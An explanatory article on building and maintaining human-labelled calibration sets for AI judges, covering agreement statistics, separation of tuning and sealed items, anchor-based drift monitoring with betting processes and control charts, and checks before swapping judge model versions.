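# Keeping calibration sets for AI judges from going stale or being overfit

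## What a calibration set for an AI judge is and what it is used for

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of other AI systems. It follows a prompt (written instructions) and usually a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer. Some judges mark each output pass or fail, while others give a score or pick the better of two outputs. Companies use them because people cannot read everything their systems produce. At Netflix, for example, a language model writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a recommended title. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that checked hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week.

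AI judges make mistakes, so teams use calibration sets to check them against people. Each item in a calibration set contains an output of the kind the judge will grade and a label from one or more human graders. The judge grades the same items without access to the labels, and the team compares its verdicts with them. Expert labels are expensive, which keeps the sets small. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a guide from Google, recommends 30 to 50 items, while Netflix began its online experiments with about 900. Google's guide calls the set an "alignment dataset", and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) calls it an "audit set".

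Some teams run a judge for a long time before they make this check. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) examined a judge already in use that decided whether AI-written database queries answered the questions asked. Two of the researchers labelled 234 queries, mostly ones the judge had flagged. The judge had rejected 77% of the queries they considered correct. Most of these errors occurred because the judge treated unusual but legitimate codes in the data as invalid and faulted queries for including them.

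"Calibration" here means agreement with people, which is also how Liu and colleagues use the word. In machine learning, it can also mean that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a judge and a human expert grade the same 100 outputs. Each passes 70, and they agree on 60 passes and 20 fails.

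| | Human: pass | Human: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Judge: fail | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two verdicts match, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Sensitivity is the share of human-passed outputs that the judge also passes, here 60 out of 70, or 0.86. Specificity is the share of human-failed outputs that the judge also fails, here 20 out of 30, or 0.67. This judge therefore passes a third of the bad outputs despite 80% raw agreement. Conventions differ on which verdict counts as "positive". Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* treats a fail as the positive result, so "recall" in that guide is the specificity defined here.

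Two graders who hand out verdicts at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, both graders pass 70% of items. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass an item with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both would fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, so the judge's agreement is roughly halfway between chance and perfect. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a negative value means it is worse.

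Published values are often higher. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written tools that look for bugs in code, reports raw agreement of 0.927 between its judge and human graders on 600 labels. Chance agreement was 0.506, so kappa was 0.85. Across ten medical studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), kappa between judges and experts ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. But raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on several public sets. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, raw agreement exceeded kappa by an average of 24 percentage points. One judge, Llama 3.3 70B, matched 66% of the labels but had a kappa of 0.28.

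Raw agreement and kappa can each mislead when read alone if one verdict is rare. If people pass 90 of 100 outputs, a judge that passes everything reaches 90% raw agreement while catching no bad outputs. Its kappa is 0, which correctly shows that it agrees with people no more than chance would predict. But kappa can also make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose people fail 2 outputs in 100 and the judge fails 2 different ones. They agree on 96 items, but chance agreement is slightly above 0.96, so kappa is −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tested judges on rule-breaking by coding agents, found kappas near or below zero for this reason on rare kinds of violation. Rare labels are common in safety work, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figures.

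Sensitivity and specificity show whether a judge's errors are mostly wrong rejections or wrong acceptances, which the agreement rate alone does not. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of legal answers agreed with people in 88.3% of cases, wrongly rejected answers in 10.8%, and wrongly accepted them in only 0.9%. Its sensitivity was 0.85 and its specificity was 0.97. A team can largely trust the approvals of a judge this strict but needs to recheck its rejections.

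These two rates also determine how far the judge's overall pass rate strays from the human one. In the table above the errors happen to cancel, and judge and human both pass 70%. Now let the graded system get worse, so that people would pass only half of its outputs. The judge passes 86% of the good half and 33% of the bad half, about 60% in all. A fall of 20 points shows up as a fall of 10. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the calibration set to undo this distortion:

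true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With unrounded inputs, the formula returns 50%. The correction's accuracy depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which are rough when the calibration set is small.

All of these measures depend on which items are in the set. Liu and colleagues found a kappa of 0.04 for their judge on the 234 mostly flagged queries, and 0.42 for the same judge on 200 queries drawn at random. Only the figure from the random sample describes the judge's typical work. The measures also depend on the labels. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, showed that simple rules based only on surface features of two competing answers, such as length, reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets. A judge may agree with such labels partly because it uses the same shortcuts.

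### Tuning, monitoring and the conflict between them

Teams use a calibration set to improve the judge (tuning) and to find out later whether it has changed (monitoring).

Teams tune a judge by repeatedly comparing its output with expert labels and revising its prompt or rubric. In Google's guide, experts first label 30 to 50 items and write down their reasons. The team then runs the judge, reads the cases where it disagrees with the experts, revises the prompt or rubric, and repeats the process until the judge's results reach a target. The guide also recommends including a few of the labelled items in the prompt as worked examples. Netflix automated much of this process. A second language model uses the judge's errors to propose a new rubric, and the system keeps whichever rubric scores best on a separate group of validation items. Tuning can produce large gains. Liu and colleagues raised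 their judge's kappa from 0.04 to 0.37 just by removing a preview of the query's results from the prompt.

Teams need to monitor their AI judges because most judges run on a model hosted by another company, which can update or withdraw it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score student essays and re-score a fixed group of 12 essays at intervals to check whether each judge had changed. One model stopped answering partway through because its provider had restricted access. Sunkavalli also compared older and newer versions of several models on the same essays and found that average scores moved by as much as 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

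Tuning a judge on a set of items makes those items less reliable for measuring it afterwards. Suppose a team rewrites its prompt until agreement on 50 items rises from 70% to 90%. Part of that gain is real and would appear on any similar items. The rest comes from wording that happens to suit these 50, and this part tends to grow with the number of attempts, so the 90% overstates how well the judge does on new work. If the provider then replaces the model, the wording may no longer suit the 50 items, and agreement on them can fall further than agreement on ordinary work. Tuning on the same 50 again can return the figure to 90% whether or not agreement on other work has recovered. Items pasted into the prompt are the least reliable for measurement, because the judge's instructions then contain the correct verdicts.

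The remedy is to divide the labelled items by use.

| Part | Rule for its use | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning set | The team may look at it freely while improving the prompt, rubric or model | Where the judge goes wrong |
| Anchor items | Items and labels stay fixed; the team re-scores them over time and never tunes on them | Whether the judge has changed |
| Sealed set | Nobody tunes on it; the team scores it only on rare, planned occasions | Whether gains from tuning are real |
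| Fresh sample | People label newly drawn items from current use | How well the judge does on today's work |

Versions of this division appear in practice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, draws the anchor items before monitoring begins and does not use them for any other calibration. Google's guide ends with a "final exam" on 15 to 20 expert-labelled items that the judge has never seen, in effect a very small sealed set. With 20 items and 80% agreement, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is about 9 percentage points, so an exam of that size can reveal only severe overfitting. During Netflix's tests, at least three people labelled each of about 300 new explanations every week. The team used these to check the judge before adding them to the tuning pool, so each check used items the judge had not been tuned on. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*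 makes a similar division for tests of AI systems themselves, separating the tests that guide improvement from those that catch a decline.

A group of anchor items is also called a canary set, and Sunkavalli calls the 12 fixed essays "identity canaries". A canary string, by contrast, is a unique marker that an author places in a document so that AI developers can recognise the document and filter it out of their training data.

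### Why teams score the same items again

Drawing new items for every check would avoid most of the problems with reuse, but it would require far more labelling and make comparisons between dates much less precise.

A team might check a judge in January and again in June, using a different random sample of 200 items each time. If the judge agrees with people about 80% of the time, each measurement has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. The difference between the two measurements includes the chance error of both, so its standard error is √(2.8² + 2.8²), or about 4 points.

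If the team scores the same 200 items on both dates, most of that error cancels, because an item that was hard in January is still hard in June. Only the items that the judge gets right on one date and wrong on the other show whether it got better or worse. The standard error of the difference is approximately √(p / n), where p is the share of items that changed in this way and n is the total number of items. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this formula to comparisons between AI systems. If correctness changes on 10% of the items, the standard error is √(0.10 / 200), or about 2.2 percentage points.

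At the usual 5% significance level, a team has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of about 6 points if it reuses the same items, or about 11 points if it uses different ones. To match the precision of the repeated set with different items, it would need 640 newly labelled items on each date. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general because they add power at no extra cost. The advantage shrinks as more items flip and disappears at 32%, the rate to expect if the judge's errors in June were unrelated to those in January. A team that monitors the results continuously also needs a sequential test, which limits false alarms however often the team checks.

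### What can change

When a judge and people begin to disagree more on current work, there are four possible causes. The system being graded may have changed and now produce outputs that the judge handles badly. The judge may have changed through a new model version, prompt or setting, which is called judge drift. The mix of incoming work may have shifted, as when new categories and seasonal titles enter Netflix's catalogue. Or the human standard may have changed. Netflix's experts, for example, revise their labelling guidelines when reviewers keep finding explanations that meet every criterion but are still confusing.

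A pass rate on live work cannot separate these causes. In one of Sunkavalli's comparisons, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores on identical essays by 133 points. A school that switched versions between two terms would have seen scores fall even if its students wrote just as well. Anchor items isolate changes in the judge because their outputs, mix and labels are stored and stay the same. If scores on them move by more than chance, the judge has changed. For the same reason, they cannot show when the system, the mix or the human standard changes, and Li notes that frozen labels become a weaker reference once the standard has moved. Detecting those changes takes fresh samples and new labels.

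The set can also lose its value in three ways. It becomes stale when its items or labels no longer represent what the judge has to grade. Leakage, or contamination, occurs when calibration items or their labels enter the judge's training data or prompt. Overfitting occurs when agreement improves on the calibration set but not on new items of the same kind. It usually comes from adaptive reuse, in which a team tests successive versions of the judge on the same items and uses each result to guide the next attempt. A stale set can make a judge look better or worse than it is, while leakage and overfitting usually make it look better.

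## How fixed items reveal that a judge has changed

Anchor items can help distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system, but scores on a sample of anchors also vary by chance. A team that checks them continuously must repeatedly decide whether a change in scores is large enough to matter. Li developed an anchor-based monitoring method that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

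The method runs alongside a conventional quality monitor. A cheap judge scores every output, a stronger judge scores a sample, and the monitor raises an alarm when the estimated quality falls. The monitor treats the stronger judge's scores as correct, so if that judge becomes stricter, the monitor shows a decline in quality that never happened.

### From re-scored anchors to an alarm

Scores and human labels on the anchors run from 0 to 1 on each of *R* criteria, such as helpfulness or correctness. At a steady rate, for example after every fifth live output, the software picks a random anchor and the current strong judge rescores it. Over 1,200 live outputs, that makes 240 rescorings.

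Each re-scoring produces a gap between the judge's score *y* and the human label *h*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

A value of 0.5 means the judge and the human label agree exactly, and a lower value means the judge is harsher. The judge scores every anchor once before monitoring begins, and the mean of *g* becomes the baseline, *q*. Only departures from this baseline count as evidence of a change, so the judge does not have to match people at the start.

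The evidence builds up like a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. Each re-scoring multiplies the wealth by

e = 1 + λ(q − g)

where λ is the size of the bet. Wealth grows when the gap falls below the baseline and shrinks when the gap rises above it. A second process bets on a more lenient judge, using 1 + λ(g − q). (The paper's description of the two directions reverses them, but the formulas work as stated here.) The software sets λ from earlier gaps only, before it sees the new one. It also caps λ at 1/(1 − q) for the harsher direction and 1/q for the lenient one, so that wealth cannot become negative.

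With two processes for each of the R criteria, there are 2R processes in total. The anchors trigger an alarm when any process reaches a wealth of 2R/α, where α is the false-alarm probability the team will accept. With five criteria and α = 0.1, the threshold is 100.

If the baseline is 0.5 and the judge's scores drop by 0.15, the average gap falls to 0.425. If every gap took exactly that value and λ stayed at 1, each re-scoring would multiply the wealth by 1.075. The wealth would pass 100 after 64 re-scorings, or 320 live outputs at one re-scoring per five live outputs. In practice the gaps vary between anchors, which slows the growth, while larger bets can speed it up.

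### Why the alarm is "anytime-valid"

If the judge has not changed, an anytime-valid test on the anchors has a probability of at most α of *ever* raising a false alarm. This holds however often the team looks at the results and whenever it decides to stop.

If the judge is unchanged, *g* averages *q*, so the multiplier *e* averages 1 and the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100, and the probability of getting there is *p*. The average final wealth is then at least 100 × *p*. Since that average is 1, *p* is at most 1/100. This is Ville's inequality. If ten processes each have at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that any of them raises one is at most 10%. The argument doesn't require a bell-shaped distribution or an end date fixed in advance.

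An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% false-alarm rate if the team runs it once, at a planned time. Running it again on each new score adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests on a rolling window share most of their data, so the probability rises more slowly, but it still rises as the team runs more tests.

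Li measured this on anchors from two public datasets. HelpSteer2 contains AI assistants' responses with human ratings, and TL;DR contains rated summaries of Reddit posts. Li ran a rolling z-test, which compares the recent average gap with the baseline, at the 5% level after every re-scoring. On streams where nothing changed, the z-test raised false alarms 75% of the time on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR, compared with 3% on each for the betting process.

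The z-test detected real changes quickly, but many of its alarms were false. In 16 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs, it fired before the change. Its detection rate was 73% for every kind of change tested, which matches the share of runs in which it had not already fired.

### Deciding whether the system or the judge changed

A changed judge may set off alarms on both the system monitor and the anchors. Li combines the two alarms using a guard window, a waiting period of *W* outputs after a system alarm.

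| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither monitor raises an alarm | No change |
| The anchors raise an alarm, either without a system alarm or no later than *W* outputs after one | Judge |
| The system monitor raises an alarm and the anchors stay silent through the guard window | System |

If both alarms occur within the window, the verdict is "judge", because a changed judge makes the system alarm unreliable. A real decline in the system can therefore go unreported if it coincides with a judge change. The team has to establish a new baseline for the judge before it can trust the system monitor again.

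Changes in the system cannot affect the anchors, so the probability of blaming the judge when only the system changed is at most α, whatever the length of the window. The probability of the opposite mistake, blaming the system for a change in the judge, has no fixed limit. This mistake occurs when the system monitor raises its alarm more than *W* outputs before the anchors do. Re-scoring anchors more often or widening the window makes it less likely. A more sensitive system monitor makes it more likely, because the monitor reacts sooner when the judge becomes stricter. A team that improves its system monitor may therefore also need to re-score anchors more often.

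### How well it worked

Li tested the method on 1,498 items from each dataset, with five criteria for HelpSteer2 and four for TL;DR. Each simulated stream had 1,200 outputs, and any change began at output 300. Li ran 60 random seeds per condition with α = 0.1 for each monitor.

The original strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the version change, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced it and scored up to 0.07 higher on most criteria. In the prompt change, Gemini 3.1 Pro received stricter instructions, including to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of the five HelpSteer2 criteria and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR. Li also tested an artificial drop of 0.25 with added noise.

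The version change was subtle, and detecting it took a large anchor budget.

| Anchors | Re-scoring rate | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 20 | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | 1 in 8 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | 1 in 5 | 100% | 83% |

Even with the largest budget, the median delay was about 500 outputs on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. The number of anchors and the re-scoring rate change together in the table, so their effects cannot be separated. The rate probably matters more for speed, since it determines how many scores arrive. In a separate test with the stricter prompt, Li kept 200 anchors and raised the rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5. The delay fell from 830 outputs to 430 on HelpSteer2 and from 640 to 202 on TL;DR. More anchors still help, because a small set may not represent how the judge treats other work.

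Too few re-scorings also led to wrong verdicts. In tests with the artificial drop, using 50 anchors re-scored at a rate of 1 in 20 and a guard window of 50, the method wrongly attributed a change in the judge alone to the system in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 58 of 60 TL;DR runs. The anchors took more than 400 outputs to show the change, and by then the system monitor had usually raised its alarm. With 200 anchors re-scored at a rate of 1 in 5, the delay fell to 120–140 outputs, and the wrong verdicts fell to 0 on HelpSteer2 and 5 on TL;DR.

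The version change was a poor test of whether a judge change gets mistaken for a system decline, because the system monitor looks only for falling scores and the new model mostly raised them. The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered scores, which can trigger a false system alarm. Across 120 runs per dataset, widening the guard window from 50 to 300 outputs cut "system" verdicts from 29 to 10 on HelpSteer2 and from 5 to 0 on TL;DR. Half of these runs also included a real decline in the system, and 7 of the 10 remaining "system" verdicts came from that half. Those 7 verdicts missed the judge change but correctly identified the system's decline.

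These results cover only a few judge changes. Li collected the judges' scores once and built every stream from the stored scores, so the 60 seeds are 60 simulations of the same change. They show how much the outcome depends on which items arrive and when, but not how often the method would catch the next model update.

The 200-anchor version of the method cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every live output, and the anchors accounted for roughly a third of that.

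### How many anchors a team needs

A team that knows when its judge is changing can use far fewer anchors. In Sunkavalli's comparisons of old and new versions, a test of whether the average score difference was zero caught each of four of the five changes at least 86% of the time with 20 anchor essays. It needed about 100 essays to catch the smallest change, 19 points on a 1,000-point scale, 99% of the time.

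A standard approximation gives the number of anchors needed for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level:

n ≈ (2.8 × s / d)²

Here *d* is the average shift the team wants to detect, and *s* is the standard deviation of the score differences across items. In Sunkavalli's data, *s* ranged from 47 to 104 points. If *s* is 50, detecting a 20-point shift takes about 49 anchors, and detecting a 10-point shift takes four times as many. With 12 anchors, the number Sunkavalli used for routine checks, the team could reliably detect only shifts of about 40 points or more.

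Tracking the judge's agreement with people is a less efficient way to detect a change than tracking its scores. A test based on kappa had a 77% chance of detecting the largest shift, 133 points, with 20 essays and a 93% chance with 50. Kappa also doesn't show whether the judge became harsher or more lenient, which the team needs to know to correct the judge's scores.

Li's method needs more data than Sunkavalli's test, partly because it monitors continuously for a change that could come at any time. It also compares each new gap with the average gap across all anchors, while Sunkavalli's test is more precise because it compares each essay's new score with its old one. For an announced update, a team can therefore score all its anchors with both versions before switching, and use continuous monitoring for unannounced changes.

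Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, also propose a check before switching. Their audit takes about 200 judge calls, and they put the minimum at around 24 anchors spread across good, flawed and ordinary items. They recommend a larger check when a result falls close to a decision threshold.

### Control charts and rank correlations

Factories have long used control charts to notice when a process has shifted, and the same charts can track a judge. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small departures from normal:

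Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − c)

Here *xₜ* is the latest departure from the baseline and *c* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart signals a change when *S* passes a threshold. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) instead blends each new result with the previous average:

zₜ = w·xₜ + (1 − w)·zₜ₋₁

A small weight *w* makes the chart average over a longer history, which helps it detect small, lasting shifts. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) uses EWMA charts to detect changes in the data that a prediction model receives. Its charts are one-sided, so they signal only increases in the monitored quantity. A team watching a judge would need a chart for each direction, since judges can become harsher or more lenient.

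Control charts and betting processes have the same basic form. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alarm as the first moment when a running statistic exceeds a threshold chosen to control false alarms. The threshold for a betting process follows from α and the number of criteria, while teams usually set the threshold for a control chart from a model or from past data in which nothing changed.

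Li compared the betting process with Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, after setting its threshold on 60 separate streams that contained no change. All methods received the same anchor scores, with 200 anchors re-scored at a rate of 1 in 5. Each cell gives the result for HelpSteer2 first and TL;DR second.

| Method | False alarms | Version change detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
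| Betting process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |

The 97% for the version change is below the 100% reported earlier, probably because this comparison excludes alarms raised before the change. Page–Hinkley kept false alarms low but missed most of the subtle version changes. A chart's sensitivity depends on its allowance, so other settings might do better.

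Control charts can also track how often people disagree with the judge on current work. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes CUSUM charts of clinicians' disagreement with a judge in random audits. Unlike an anchor alarm, a rise in disagreement could come from the judge, the clinical system or a new mix of patients. The paper therefore recommends reviewing all three, along with the rubric. It also warns that switching off a judge that blocks unsafe outputs may remove a safeguard, so the team should test its fallback first.

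Rank correlations show whether the judge still puts the anchors in the same order. Without ties, Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that two sets of scores order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways, so a value of 1 means an identical order. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) suggests computing it between a judge's past and current scores on fixed anchors as an optional check for drift.

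Even an unchanged judge may order items differently on a second pass, so tau needs a realistic baseline. Zhang and Yang scored research proposals twice with the same judge versions and found a tau of 0.68 to 0.82 for most versions and 0.34 for one unreliable version. Between old and new versions, tau was 0.61, 0.51 and 0.18 for three model families, in each case lower than either version's agreement with itself. Version changes can shift scores, reorder items or make a judge give nearly everything the same score. Tau doesn't detect a uniform shift, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. Li's method can miss a reordering that leaves the average gap unchanged. A team that uses both scores and rankings needs both kinds of check.

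### What an alarm or silence means

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that an unchanged judge keeps the same average gap as at the start. This held in Li's simulations because an unchanged judge always returned its stored scores. Live judges are less consistent. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gave three judges the same 100 code changes twice, with the same prompt, and each judge repeated its pass-or-fail verdict on only 86 to 91 of them. Changes at the provider may explain some of the disagreement. But if a judge's scores vary from run to run, a single pass gives a slightly wrong baseline. The bets are then slightly unfair, and over a long enough period the error can build into a false alarm. Scoring the anchors several times at the start and averaging the results reduces this risk.

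Interpreting the result also requires that the human labels remain valid and that the anchors have stayed out of the judge's tuning and training.

| | Both conditions hold | Labels are outdated | Judge was tuned or trained on the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | The judge has probably changed | The judge has probably changed, but it may now be closer to the current standard | The judge may have changed on the anchors but not on other work |
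| **Silence** | The anchors show no shift large enough to detect | The judge may be consistently applying an old standard | The judge may have changed on other work but not on the anchors |

The anchor labels stay fixed, so only a change in the judge's scores can move the average gap between scores and labels. Outdated labels therefore do not trigger an alarm by themselves, but they do affect whether a change looks good or bad. If a team updates its rubric to match a new policy and leaves the anchor labels alone, the anchors may trigger an alarm because the judge has improved.

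Tuning or training a judge on the anchors can create a false sign of change or hide a real one. Suppose a judge used to score 0.1 below people, and a new version has learned the anchors' labels. The gap disappears on the anchors, so the judge appears more lenient, even if it is as harsh as before on everything else. If a team instead retunes the prompt on the anchors after each model update, the anchor scores can stay the same even though the judge's scoring of other work has changed.

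Even when both conditions hold, fixed items can miss problems. Li's method pools all topics, so it may not detect a change that affects only one, such as code. A judge that has not changed can also be wrong about new kinds of output. Jiapeng Li used three fixed judges to grade code changes from 35 configurations of an AI coding agent and compared the verdicts with software tests. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of the changes that failed the tests, depending on the configuration that wrote them. All three judges tended to accept more failures from the stronger configurations. Fixed anchors contain none of these new outputs, so Jiapeng Li recommends keeping the anchors to detect changes in the judge and also checking a random sample of current outputs against tests or expert review at each release.

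## What fixed items miss when the judge model is replaced

A team that replaces its judge model needs to know how the new scores differ from the old ones and whether it can correct for the difference. Anchor items can mislead the team on both points, because the new model may treat them differently from the other items it scores.

Zhang and Yang measured this with three pairs of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and hold fixed. Each pair was an older and a newer version from one family: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. The models scored research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions, which came with human reviewers' ratings. The 48 anchors were 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 natural proposals. A separate pool of 300 proposals represented ordinary work. The project took 14,882 judge calls. Zhang and Yang preregistered the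 main tests, fixing each stage's prompts and analysis code before seeing that stage's scores, and later added some exploratory checks.

### Three kinds of change

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for an item *x* as

score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here *z(x)* lists the judge's assessments of separate qualities, such as soundness and novelty, and *w* is the weight it gives to each. The constant *b* raises or lowers every weighted total, and *g* converts the result into a score on the rubric's scale. A new version of the judge can change any of these.

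| Change | What moves | Sign in the scores | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted scale | *b* | Scores rise or fall, but items keep their order | Convert old scores to the new scale |
| Changed order | *w* | Items swap places | Re-score old items with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| Lost resolution | *g* | Good and bad items get the same score | Do not use the new judge with this prompt |

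Converting old scores to the new judge's scale cannot correct for a change in how the judge ranks proposals. Suppose the old judge gave two proposals a 6 and the new judge gives one a 5 and the other a 7. A formula based only on the old score must give both proposals the same result, so it cannot match the new judge on both. The average is still 6, so comparing averages alone would not reveal the change.

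### How the three replacements differed

The table gives each shift in standard deviations of the two versions' scores. Separation is the gap between the average scores of the sound and flawed anchors, divided by the spread within those groups. A higher value means the judge tells the two groups apart more clearly. The pool figures cover 220 proposals for Qwen and Gemma and all 300 for Mistral.

| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Separation, old → new |
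|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 |

Qwen came closest to a plain shift of scale, and its anchors gave roughly the right size for that shift. Gemma looked clearly stricter on the anchors, but its shift on the pool was about a third as large, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter.

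Gemma's average shift was small because large changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the top third. The average therefore depends on the mix of items. With these figures, a set made up of half weak proposals and a quarter each of middling and strong ones would show an average shift of about 0.24 towards strictness, while a set with half strong proposals and a quarter each of the others would show one of about 0.07 towards leniency.

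This change of order was probably an improvement. Gemma 4 separated sound from flawed anchors far better than Gemma 3 did, and its scores had the highest correlation of the six models with the reviewers' soundness ratings (0.59, against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others). Comparing old and new scores shows only that they differ, so deciding which version is better requires human labels.

Mistral's new version was worse than the old one at separating proposals by score. It gave 93% of its pool scores the same value, so 86% of the pairs of proposals were tied. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the sound ones. The failure was in turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the new version's scores from 0.31 to 0.53,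 still below the old version's 0.94. Changing the temperature, which controls randomness, made little difference.

The same Mistral version worked as a judge of code. On 48 code samples, half with planted bugs, its separation was 1.50, close to the old version's 1.66, although it was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient. A team that judged proposals but took its anchors from code review would have missed the collapse. Anchors need to come from the task the judge performs, and the team needs to score them with the prompt it uses for that task.

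Order matters most to teams that use a judge to select the best items. In all three pairs, switching versions changed more of the top 30% of the pool than scoring the pool twice with one version did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Switching to a different family was usually more disruptive, changing 40% to 77% of the top group across 12 pairings.

### Why corrections fail on individual items

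A team that finds a shifted scale can try to convert its old scores with a straight line:

new score ≈ γ × old score + δ

Zhang and Yang fitted this line on 24 anchors and required it to remove at least two-thirds of the average gap on other proposals. It failed for both Qwen and Gemma. For Qwen, it turned a gap of 0.18 standard deviations into one of 0.20 in the opposite direction. For Gemma, it widened the gap from 0.06 to 0.74. The old Gemma had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, a range too narrow to show how lower scores should convert.

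Fitting the line on random items from the pool worked better for Qwen. With 80 items, the typical correction removed 81% of Qwen's average gap but only 25% of Gemma's. Individual scores barely improved for either model. Even a line fitted on the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in how far each item's score had moved.

For Qwen, much of that variation was probably noise, since two measurements of each item's change correlated at only 0.25. For Gemma the correlation was 0.81, so most of its item-by-item changes were real, and a formula based only on the old score could not recover them.

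Sunkavalli found the same contrast between averages and individual items in essay scoring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 gave scores 133 points apart. Correcting each model separately against 100 human-scored essays cut that gap to 0.1 points on average, with a typical error of 6.6 points in any one correction. The human-scored essays were drawn at random from the collection being scored, which may explain why they fixed the average when Zhang and Yang's constructed anchors did not. But individual decisions remained poor. After a similar correction, one of the harshest judges still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000.

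Adding the same neutral background facts about each proposal to both prompts did not close the gap either. Zhang and Yang found that it narrowed by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance. Facts unrelated to the proposal had at least as much effect.

### A check before switching

Zhang and Yang propose scoring the anchors several times with both versions and then applying three checks in order.

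| Check | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | One score covers more than 50% of items, or separation is below 0.30 | Do not deploy the new judge |
| Order | Kendall's tau between the versions is lower than each version's tau with itself | Re-score old items, or keep the old judge |
| Scale | The versions disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions | Fit a correction on the anchors |

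The thresholds are provisional. Zhang and Yang chose them by convention and formalised them after they had data from the replacements, so the rules' success on those three pairs is weak evidence. They then froze the thresholds for separation and for disagreement over decisions, and tested them on two pairs of commercial models accessed through an API.

GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors. Separation stayed high, at 3.11, and the versions disagreed on 12.5% of decisions about whether a proposal scored at least 6. Under the rules, these results called for a correction. That was the right action, but the anchor results underestimated how much the versions differed. On 220 pool proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and the disagreement was 33%. A correction fitted on the anchors reduced that disagreement only to 19%.

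In the other pair, DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its "flash" model, with a separation of 2.12 and 16.7% disagreement. Under the rules, the recommended action was again a correction, but the researchers did not score the pool with this pair, so the size of the problem in ordinary work is unknown.

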